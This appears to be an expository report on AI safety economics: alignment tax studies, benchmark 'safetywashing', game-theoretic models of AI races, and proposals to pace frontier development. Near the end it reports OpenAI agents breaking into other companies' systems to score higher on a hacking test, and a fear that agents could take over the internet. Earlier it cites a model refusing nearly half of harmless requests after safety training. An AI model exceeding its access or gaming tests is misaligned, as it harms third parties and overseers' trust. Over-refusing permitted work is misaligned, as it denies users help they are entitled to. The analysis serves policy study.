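Unlike a private certificate, they also give a government reports on internal use and serious incidents, from which it can learn what to test. Ziosi presents gathering such evidence as the main purpose of SB 53. If Congress later requires approval before release, regulators who have spent two years reading these reports could publish clear criteria before the first application arrives. That could spare AI developers much of the delay that makers of new medical devices faced.

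## Does safety work make AI more capable or easier to sell?

Current laws mostly let developers decide how much safety work to do. If a stricter standard required more, its effect on frontier progress would depend on how much that work also improved the models. Suppose a developer has to move 10% of its researchers from capabilities to safety. Progress slows by about 5% if safety research adds half as much capability per researcher as capabilities research, and by 10% if it adds none. If it adds twice as much, progress speeds up by 10%, but then the developer should have moved the researchers without being told to. A standard therefore speeds up frontier progress in this way only if developers have overlooked something useful, which the strong version of the Porter hypothesis also requires.

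### How human feedback made models more useful

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text, which does not make it good at following requests. When OpenAI researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced a list of other story ideas. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI's alignment team dealt with this problem. The team hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked different answers to the same request, and the team trained a second model to predict the rankings. The team then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly.

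The contractors preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, even when it had 1.3 billion internal values to the original GPT-3's 175 billion. When both were the larger size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. People who had not helped to train the model preferred it about as strongly, so the team had not simply fitted it to its contractors' tastes. InstructGPT also made up facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks where the answer should have come only from a supplied text. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. The small model was better than the large one at using what it knew, but it did not know more.

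It is less clear how much of this was safety work. The team wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless, and helpfulness improved the most. The training made InstructGPT easier to direct, for good or bad purposes. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but much more when asked to be toxic, and it usually obeyed harmful instructions.

OpenAI used much the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022, and other developers soon adopted it. They later used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, to produce models that reason at length before answering. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that gains in capability increasingly came from methods applied after the initial training. Human feedback did not produce all of these gains, but an alignment team helped develop one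 of the main ways of improving AI products, even though no standard required it to.

### What safety training costs

The *alignment tax* is the performance or cost that a developer gives up to make a model safer. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the part that falls on reasoning as

tax = max(0, *R*<sub>before</sub> − *R*<sub>after</sub>)

where *R* is the model's score on reasoning problems before and after safety training. A fall from 65 to 60 is a tax of 5 points, and a rise counts as no tax. InstructGPT paid a tax of this kind on translation and reading comprehension, though Ouyang and colleagues removed most of it by mixing some of the original training text into the later training. They warned that developers might not adopt a safety method with a high tax.

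Reasoning models have sometimes lost much more capability from safety training. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, did similar experiments on a 7-billion-parameter model, and Sun and colleagues tested models of several sizes.

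| Safety training | Average reasoning or general score | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Short refusals (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4 → 32.5 | 60% → 1% |
| Long reasoning about each request (Huang and colleagues) | 63.4 → 56.3 | 60% → 31% |
| Short refusals (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8 → 18.5 | 55% → 1% |
| Short refusals in the model's own words (Xie and colleagues) | 57.8 → 48.7 | 55% → 2% |
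| Safety and reasoning trained together, 7-billion model (Sun and colleagues) | 65.5 → 64.8 | 47% → 2% |

The studies used different tests, so the scores are comparable only within each one.

After training on short refusals, Huang and colleagues' model was worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training, when it scored 40.8. Every example contained the same brief thought followed by a refusal, which may have taught the model to think less about everything. Xie and colleagues suspected that the main problem was training a model on text unlike its own. They had their model rephrase the examples before they trained it on them, and it kept far more of its ability. Ten examples were enough to make it refuse effectively, which suggests that it could already recognise many harmful requests.

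Sun and colleagues reduced the tax further. At each step of training, their method calculates one change that would improve safety, *s*, and another that would improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, it replaces *s* with

*s* − (*s·r* ÷ |*r*|²) *r*

which removes the part of the safety change that directly opposes reasoning. For example, if a change moves the model two units in a harmless direction and one unit against reasoning, the method keeps the two and drops the one. Average scores on mathematics, coding and knowledge rose slightly in their models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion internal values. For the largest, with 671 billion, they report only a knowledge test, on which the score fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

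*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defined the safety tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause. Sun and colleagues' results are good evidence that the loss is not inevitable, at least for average scores. But the averages hide some losses. The 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test, for example, fell from 39.8 to 33.7.

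It also became too cautious. Before safety training, it refused 4.7% of harmless requests that looked dangerous. Afterwards it refused 47.7%, or 22.3% if the training included harmless examples. The reasoning scores seem to come from the version that refused 47.7%, because the safety scores match. The requests were designed to be confusing, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, but refusing customers' legitimate questions still makes the product worse.

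All these experiments used open-weight models and researchers' own training methods. Leading developers combine many kinds of training and rarely publish comparisons with and without the safety training, so outsiders can't tell how much capability their models lose to it. The experiments do suggest that much of the loss comes from crude methods and should shrink as the methods improve.

### Do safety tests just measure capability?

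If safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can meet a safety standard by building a more capable model. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked how often safety scores rise with capability. They combined the results of dozens of models on 12 ability tests into one capability score, which captured about 70% of the differences between chat models. They then calculated the correlation between this score and each safety test, where 1 means both rank the models in the same order and −1 means they rank them in reverse order.

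| Test | What a safer model does | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 0.29 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaves ethically in text-based games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |

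The ability tests had an average correlation of only 0.68 with one another, so some safety tests correlated more strongly with general capability than ability tests usually do with each other. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general capability progress as safety progress. Their correlations suggest that a standard based on TruthfulQA would reward a developer for training a larger model, while one based on sycophancy would not. The correlations don't show that safety research makes models more capable.

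Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran a larger test with 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour tended to be more closely related to capability benchmarks than to other benchmarks with the same label. In one popular bias test, often the only one developers report for new commercial models, a question mentions that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model may choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly. By contrast, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so a standard that measured only refusals would reward excessive caution.

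The link between safety and capability is weaker for *agents*, models that carry out tasks using other software. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues found that models with more general knowledge completed more customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but were no better at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional office scenarios. In the office scenarios, the correlation was −0.44 among 21 models and −0.16 among 40, too uncertain to show that more capable models behave worse.

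Wang and colleagues also found that one safety test was easy to game. Models must label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe, and about 53% of the records are unsafe. Labelling every record unsafe earns a score of 0.69, higher than the scores of five of the 21 models they tested. A developer could therefore pass a standard based on that score without making its model better at recognising danger.

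### Which kinds of safety work improve the product?

The effect on capability depends on the kind of safety work, and current standards mostly require the kinds that add little.

| Safety work | Likely effect on capability | Where current standards require it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability and following instructions | Raises it | Partly in China's answer tests; EU high-risk systems from December 2027 |
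| Safeguards against misuse | None, or a small loss | EU risk reduction; China's refusal tests; California frameworks |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Little direct effect, but uses staff and time | EU; California frameworks; voluntary US review |
| Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model | Uncertain, perhaps positive later | No specific requirement in these laws |
| Information security | None for the developer, but harder for rivals to copy | EU; California frameworks |

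This division makes sense because developers already have commercial reasons to make models reliable. A law requiring models to follow users' instructions better would change little. Standards are more useful where the developer bears the cost and other people get most of the benefit, as with safeguards against biological weapons.

Some safety work can also make models more useful. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, testers have to get the best performance out of it, and the techniques they develop may also help ordinary users. Interpretability research could help engineers understand why a model makes mistakes. Security affects the race indirectly, because a rival that can't steal a model has to train its own. This slows the spread of the technology and protects the leader's advantage, but tighter security may also make it harder for the leader's own researchers to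 share work.

### Will businesses pay for safer AI?

Safety work can also make a product easier to sell without making it more capable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to study when this happens. In the game, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing companies, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancellations, the agency faces fines or a damaged reputation.

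The provider first decides how much safety training to do. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies decide how much extra training to add and how much to sell. In simplified form, an agency's cost per booking is

*c* = *a* + *b* ÷ *s*<sup>*β*</sup>

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *s* is the total amount of safety training, and *b* and *β* set how costly accidents are and how quickly training reduces them. If *b* is $10 and *β* is 0.5, raising *s* from 100 to 400 cuts the expected cost of accidents from $1 per booking to 50 cents. Agencies are therefore willing to pay for a safer model even if their customers never ask about safety.

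Competition strengthens this incentive. An agency with lower costs can take customers from the others, and it counts those customers as a gain although the industry as a whole gains nothing from the switch. In Tsoy's equations, the benefit of safety to one agency exceeds the benefit to the industry's total profit by a factor of

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) ÷ (2 − *γ*)

where *m* is the number of agencies and *γ* runs from 0 to 1 as their services become more alike. With five agencies and *γ* at 0.8, the factor is about 3.7. If *β* is 0.5, the agencies then aim for about 2.4 times as much safety training as would maximise their joint profit.

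But more competition does not always make AI safer. With more agencies, each one sells less and has less reason to invest, so total safety training can fall. In the example with five agencies, competition leads to more investment than would maximize either the industry's profits or the sum of those profits and consumers' gains from their purchases. Neither measure directly includes the harm that accidents do to customers or anyone else.

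The provider, by contrast, may invest too little by either measure. Suppose $6 million of safety training would save ten agencies $1 million each. If the provider could recover only half of those savings through higher fees, it would lose $1 million on the training and so wouldn't do it, even though the provider and agencies together would be $4 million better off. The agencies would be willing to pay more as a group, but they negotiate separately.

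A minimum safety standard can therefore increase investment. In Tsoy's model, such a standard never reduces investment, and a moderate one can raise the industry's total profit by making the provider do training that benefits every agency. A stricter standard cuts profits, so agencies may not use AI and the provider may leave the market. Higher fines for accidents also raise both safety and costs. Subsidies would raise safety without this drawback, but taxpayers would have to fund them.

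The prediction that strict rules slow adoption depends on what Tsoy's model leaves out. In the model, safety lowers a travel agency's costs but does not make travellers want more bookings, and buyers already know how safe the AI is. The model therefore excludes cases such as a hospital that can't judge an AI system itself and might buy it only after an independent audit. It also excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that regulators enforce the rules perfectly.

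#### What managers say and what buyers do

In a randomised experiment published in 2022, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and colleagues studied demand for AI among more than a thousand American managers. They gave some managers information about existing or proposed AI regulation, then asked all of them about their plans. Those who read about regulation gave more importance to safety, privacy, bias and transparency, but were less inclined to adopt AI.

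Tsoy's model and the experiment both suggest that rules can slow diffusion. But the managers in the experiment read about new legal duties and may have expected to do the compliance work themselves. They were not choosing between a certified product and an uncertified one. A standard that put the work on the developer and gave the buyer a certificate might speed diffusion up. The experiment also measured intentions, and took place before ChatGPT made the technology familiar.

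Newer surveys suggest that distrust is common but often doesn't stop people from using AI. In 2025, KPMG and the University of Melbourne reported on a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Two thirds used AI regularly, but fewer than half were willing to trust it, and 70% thought regulation was necessary. In Census Bureau surveys up to early 2024, American businesses with no plans to use AI most often said that it did not apply to their work, which a safety certificate would not change.

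Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hinder adoption. They also report that people have taken up AI faster than they took up personal computers, while most risk management was voluntary. Trust therefore can't have been essential for most early users. It may matter more to the executives who told the Council on Foreign Relations that they needed assurance, because a hospital or bank has more to lose from a mistake than someone asking for a recipe. A credible standard could speed up adoption among those buyers, but no one has yet measured well by how much.

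### When safety pays, and when it does not

If safety work makes a model more useful or easier to sell, developers have a reason to do it even in a race. They may even compete on it, as carmakers eventually did on clean exhausts. But this also speeds up the race, because better products bring in money for the next model. Reliability standards are therefore unlikely to delay the arrival of very powerful AI.

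Other safety work gives the developer little in return. A travel agency has no use for proof that its chatbot can't help build a weapon, and most of the people such a weapon would harm are not the developer's customers. For this work, the size of the alignment tax matters a great deal. Suppose the best models gain 10 points a year on some index of capability. If safety training lowers a model's score by 1 point, its developer falls about five weeks behind a rival that skips the training, a delay it might accept. If the training lowers the score by 5 points, the developer falls six months behind, which is more than the usual gap between the leading American companies.

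Research that reduces the tax from 5 points to 1 could therefore lead many developers to take precautions without a law, although in some models of races, developers respond to a lower tax by going faster. A common rule would instead impose the tax on the rival too. The most valuable requirements in such a rule are probably those that customers will not pay for, such as protection against theft and tests for rare but catastrophic failures.

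## Do common safety standards slow an AI race?

In formal models of AI races, the effect of a common safety rule on speed depends on what the rule requires. A rule that makes every developer bear the alignment tax by doing more safety work lowers the risk of disaster but can make developers go faster. A rule that limits speed slows them directly. A rule that makes them disclose their progress can help them slow down voluntarily.

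### Why rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

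A team values its own success at 1 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the teams' "enmity". When *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε* ÷ *μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1 ÷ *n* among *n* teams, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

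*se* ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *n*, so *s* = *μ* ÷ (*en*)

If this exceeds 1, teams choose complete safety. With two teams and both *μ* and *e* equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
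| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity both increase the risk in this model, although extra teams can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. More surprisingly, information also increases the risk. A leader that can see a rival 0.1 behind it takes only as much care as its lead allows. With enmity (*e*) at 1, that means a safety level of 0.1 and a 90% chance of disaster.

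A common safety standard would help every team in this model. With two teams at a safety level of 0.5, each has an expected payoff of 0.25. A standard requiring complete safety would double that to 0.5, and the more capable team would still win. The standard would also delay the winner, since every team would give up the same amount of speed.

Making the prize less unequal has a similar effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a promise by every firm to donate a share of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose the winner donates half, and firms consider a donation 40% as bad as a disaster. The paper's formula then reduces enmity from 1 to 0.625. With two firms that don't know their capabilities, safety rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.44, even after the donation. The promise works because it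 makes losing matter less, but only if firms believe that a winner with that much power would keep it.

#### Developers can spend cheaper safety on speed

If a new tool cuts a developer's safety testing from ten weeks to five, the developer can run twice as many tests or release its model five weeks earlier. Robert Trager, Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and co-authors have studied this choice in models of AI competition, in which developers can use part of a gain in safety to move faster. Risk then falls by less than the better safety methods would suggest, and in a bad case it might not fall at all.

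This is not true of every race model. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when nobody knows any team's capability, halving the speed that teams must give up for a given level of safety doubles the level they choose, as long as they were choosing less than half of complete safety. They give up as much speed as before, so the whole improvement goes into safety. The result depends on what developers lose by waiting, which the model treats very simply.

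### A race with a shared danger and a prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long an AI race would take and how dangerous it would be. Its model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety knowledge accumulates month by month and makes later models less dangerous, so a slower developer reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge.

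Each developer tries to maximise

*U* = *e*<sup>−*H*</sup> × *e*<sup>−*rT*</sup> × (*Πp* + *B*)

Here *e* is the base of natural logarithms, not enmity. *H* is the total hazard from all developers, so the first term is the chance that no catastrophe happens. *T* is the month in which the developer finishes, and *r* is the monthly discount rate. If there is no catastrophe, each developer has a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a prize *Π*, such as market leadership. A developer's chance of winning the prize, *p*, rises with its head start.

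Gan uses *V* for the amount by which total hazard falls if every developer takes one more month. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if *V* is at least

*Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*

where *N* is the number of developers, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain.

His main example has three developers, with *r* at 0.25% a month, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5. A developer that arrives a month earlier raises its expected payoff by 0.25% because it gets its money sooner, and by another 2.5% because it is more likely to win the prize. If it waits a month while its rivals carry on, total hazard falls by only a third of *V*. It therefore waits only if a third of *V* is at least 2.75%, which means *V* must be at least about 8.3%.

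That hurdle has three parts: 0.25 percentage points from discounting, 0.5 from the shared hazard and 7.5 from the contest for the prize. If the developers decided together, only the discounting part would remain, because some developer wins the prize however long they all take.

| | Hurdle per month | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
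| Three developers race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed does not affect the prize | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common speed limit | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common speed limit that may add at most 12 months | Does not apply | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The speed limit in the third row maximizes the developers' joint payoff. It would almost stop capability research at first, though the developers' computing power doubles every six months in the model. The last row is much closer to something a government might try. A year's delay would cut the risk substantially but leave it at almost one in two.

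These numbers are a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that offered them as judgments in a worked example. He also assumed that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research, then chose *κ* to produce that result. The model therefore can't show that real developers race mainly for the prize, but it does show that impatience and shared danger would be far too weak to explain such a fast race if the danger were this great.

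The contest's measured importance also depends on whether Gan removes it first or second. Removing it first eliminates 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common speed limit. If he first makes developers count all the danger they cause, removing the contest eliminates only 39% of that difference. The contest and developers' failure to count all the danger make each other worse, so a policy that weakened either would help.

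### Requiring more safety work could speed up the race

Gan also tested a rule that requires every developer to use more of its computing power for safety but lets it choose how much to use for research.

| Required share for safety | Share that racing developers give to research | Risk when racing | Risk with a common speed limit as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
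| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety research cuts the risk by less than a third, while a speed limit with the same safety research cuts it to 4.1%. This is partly because better safety knowledge makes a month of delay less valuable, so developers go faster. Under Gan's formula for arrival times, takeoff would shorten from 18 months to about 16, so a standard that people supported to make AI safer would make very powerful AI arrive sooner.

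However, the faster race cancels only about a quarter of the benefit. Gan's results for more productive safety research imply that the risk would have fallen to about 46% if developers had kept research at 50%. Most of the remaining risk comes from having only 18 months to learn how to make such systems safe.

Gan's model may also exaggerate the speedup, because the extra computing power for research comes from customers. Customers get 45% of the computing power at the start, but none when safety gets 25% and research gets 75%. A real developer that did this would lose its income and probably its investors, but the model gives no value to serving customers during takeoff.

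If developers instead kept 45% of their computing power for customers, the extra safety work would have to draw on research's share, which would fall from 50% to 30%. By the same formula, takeoff would lengthen to about 21 months. So a common safety requirement could bring powerful AI forward by about two months or delay it by about three, depending on whether the computing power comes from customers or from research. A regulator that wanted the delay would have to limit research as well as require safety work.

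Gan finds a similar pattern when safety research becomes more productive instead of more plentiful. If it yields 25% more knowledge, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at the old speed, but racing developers speed up, raising research to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tested, this speedup cancels between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. Better safety methods are still clearly worth having in this model. The audits in the White House Accord could reduce the risk in the same way, but they would not slow the race without a limit on speed.

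### More developers, open publication and restraint by one developer

A larger number of developers makes each one race harder in Gan's main model.

| Developers | Hurdle per month | Computing power for research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With four developers, all resources not used for safety go to research. A rule that drove out one of three leading developers would lengthen the race by almost ten months, though compliance costs rarely threaten leading companies.

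The result also depends on how danger is assumed to change with the number of developers. Gan's main model holds the industry's total hazard constant at a given research share, so when there are more developers, each causes less of the hazard and has less reason to care about it. If each developer's hazard instead stays the same as others join, the contest's part of the hurdle is highest with three developers, and research can fall as more join. Total risk still rose with each extra developer in the cases he calculated, which ranged from one to five developers.

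Open publication could slow the race more than any safety requirement. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, so the contest would disappear. Each developer's research would also advance everyone together, so the developer would take account of all the danger its work added. Gan shows that developers would then choose the same pace as under a common speed limit, without anyone enforcing one.

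The practical difficulties are large. A developer that published a few months late would keep a head start for those months, and one that kept its best methods secret would again have a reason to hurry. Foreign rivals could read the findings too. Gan also considers only the danger from AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, not the danger from criminals and terrorists who might use what the developers published. Publishing only safety research would avoid some of these problems, but developers would still compete.

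A developer that slows down alone reduces the risk much less than a common limit would. If it cuts research to 0.06% of its computing power, its two rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it bound all three. A milder cut to 10% achieves 30% of the reduction from a common limit. If the prize were smaller relative to the developers' other business, Gan's equations predict that a little restraint by one developer would make the others speed up slightly.

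### What changes if the danger is lower

Many people will find a 75% risk of catastrophe implausible, so Gan repeated his calculations with 25%.

| | 75% risk when racing | 25% risk when racing |
|---|---|---|
| Hurdle for a racing developer, per month | 8.3% | 1.7% |
| Risk under a common speed limit | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| Research share under a common speed limit | 0.06% | 0.72% |
| Contest's share of the difference in risk, if he removes it first | 91% | 69% |
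| Contest's share, average of both orders | 65% | 44% |

A common speed limit still cuts the risk by 21 percentage points, but the shared danger now matters slightly more than the contest. The method fails if the risk is below about 12%, because the other two forces alone would push developers past the 50% research share that Gan assumed, and no value of *κ* can reproduce it. In surveys that he cites, AI researchers' median estimate of the risk is 5 to 10%. Those estimates cover a longer and less specific future than his takeoff period, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, anyone who accepts a risk that low can't use his numbers to judge how much a rule would slow the race.

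His model also fails to reproduce the assumed race if takeoff would last less than about 13 months at full speed. In that case, each month spent near a dangerous level of capability adds more risk, so hurrying through becomes more attractive. It would be useful to know whether developers expect a takeoff this short, because those who do will resist a speed limit for safety as well as profit.

### When rivals might slow down without a speed limit

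In Gan's model, developers choose their research shares once and cannot react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety progresses at a fixed rate *g*, expressed as a fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm does not get ahead of safety. If it does, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits forever.

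A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate *α* and shrinks with its rival's at a rate *β*. When both advance at top speed, their profits grow at *α* − *β*. "Pacing" means that they advance only as fast as safety does. Starting level with each other and with safety, the firms earn more from pacing together than from racing together if

*λ* ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

where *λ*, the "effective hazard", is the steady rate of disaster that would make racing worth exactly what it is worth under the actual risk.

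Suppose safety progresses at half the firms' top speed, so *g* is 0.5, and *α* − *β* is 0.10 a year. Racing makes profits grow by 10% a year and pacing by 5%. Giving up 5 percentage points of growth is worthwhile if it removes a hazard of at least 5% a year.

But a firm that slows down while its rival races loses more, because it gives up its own growth without slowing the rival's. Its loss is then (1 − *g*)*α*, or 15% a year if *α* is 0.30 and *β* is 0.20. The model therefore has three regions.

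| Effective hazard per year | What the firms do |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | They race, because even a joint slowdown would cost more than it saved |
| 5 to 15% | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 15% | They can pace together, and permanent racing is no longer stable |

A safety standard would serve a different purpose in each region. Below 5%, the firms would lose money by slowing down, so they would oppose a speed limit and try to evade it. People outside the firms might still want one, since Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' own losses from a disaster. Between 5% and 15%, both firms prefer to pace but may be stuck in a race because neither trusts the other. A common rule could end the race and would need little enforcement afterwards. Above 15%, a leader gains by slowing down at least briefly, even if its rival never does.

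Gan's main example seems to belong in the top region. A 75% risk over 18 months is an average hazard of about 92% a year, far above 15%, yet his developers race. They cannot respond to a rival's restraint, and Fudenberg and Koh make the very generous assumption that firms can avoid all danger by staying level with safety. The profits at stake also matter, because the upper boundary would be as high as 92% if a year at top speed multiplied a firm's own profits about sixfold. People who expect AI to transform the economy may not find that increase absurd.

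#### Faster safety progress favours pacing

If safety progresses at 80% of top speed instead of 50%, the boundaries in the example fall from 5% and 15% to 2% and 6%, because firms that pace now give up only a fifth of their growth instead of half. Fudenberg and Koh's result is therefore nearly the opposite of the worry that developers will use better safety to go faster. The paced frontier does move faster, but only because safety has kept up.

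This supports standards that require developers to share safety methods, at least if the shared methods speed up safety progress and don't just reduce the resources that current tests require. Such standards aren't guaranteed to succeed, because racing can remain stable even when safety advances almost as fast as capability. If safety has already fallen far behind, the leader in the model keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up. A late standard might therefore fail where an earlier one would have worked.

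#### Hidden progress makes pacing harder

Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, *L*, between building a capability and releasing it, to account for unreleased internal models. A firm can race in secret for a time *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is six months, the lead equals three months of work at top speed, which the rival cannot make up even by racing in response.

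In the example above, with a discount rate of 20% a year and a constant hazard of 6%, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is at most about eight months. If the hazard is 10%, they can sustain it with a delay of up to about four years, because a secret race would be much more dangerous for the cheater. If the hazard is below 5%, they can't sustain pacing no matter how open they are.

This gives disclosure standards a possibly unintended effect on speed. A rule requiring developers to report internal capabilities promptly would shorten the delay, even if it didn't limit what they could build. But the information would have to reach the rivals. A confidential report to a government helps only if the government acts on it or tells the other developers whether everyone is keeping pace.

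Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous. Their result differs from Fudenberg and Koh's because the teams in their model choose a safety level only once, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can promise to slow down and punish anyone who breaks the promise, but they need to see what the others are doing. Disclosure is therefore safer when it comes with some agreement or rule about speed, since without one a developer that learns how close its rivals are might just hurry.

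### How people behaved in a simulated race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested some of these ideas on 338 people online. Pairs of players acted as competing technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and also paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so the average was nine.

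The player who had gone further won a prize of 100 units, or the two players split it if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version.

Two players who always chose Safe for nine rounds would earn 59 units each. If they always chose Unsafe, each would expect about 61 units in the 10% version, 27 in the 60% version and 7 in the 90% version. A common rule that made both play Safe would therefore have helped them greatly in the two riskier versions, but players often chose Unsafe in all three.

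Neither of the two main predictions the researchers had registered in advance held up. Players did not choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate test, did not predict their choices.

When the researchers looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied their opponents. If the race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high when the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe.

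The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In one analysis, when both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third, but this effect was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.048). In another, which left out the player's first choice in the game, the effect was smaller and could have been chance (*p* = 0.113). The pattern seems to reverse slightly when the player had just chosen Unsafe and the opponent had chosen Safe. The researchers tried these analyses after their predictions had failed, so the result needs confirming in a new experiment.

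Copying matters more for safety standards than falling behind does. If one developer's carelessness makes the next one careless, a rule that stops the first from cutting corners would also prevent some of the unsafe decisions that would have followed. However, the players were not running companies, and a setback hurt only the player who suffered it. People might take more risks when others share the damage, or fewer when the damage is catastrophic.

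### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

By mid-2026, people inside the leading companies said they were caught in this kind of race. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also said companies might have to pace development. OpenAI agents had just broken into other companies' systems, including Hugging Face's, to score higher on a test of hacking ability, and Altman said the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training.

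In September, Amodei proposed to slow the improvement of AI in three steps, which need not happen strictly in order.

1. Every frontier company gives independent evaluators much the same access as employees. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "unchecked" progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
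3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

He gave two reasons for doing this now. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that the Hugging Face incident had shown a group of agents working together on attacks nobody had asked for. He feared a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He does not want to halt training, and in his November essay he again rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable.

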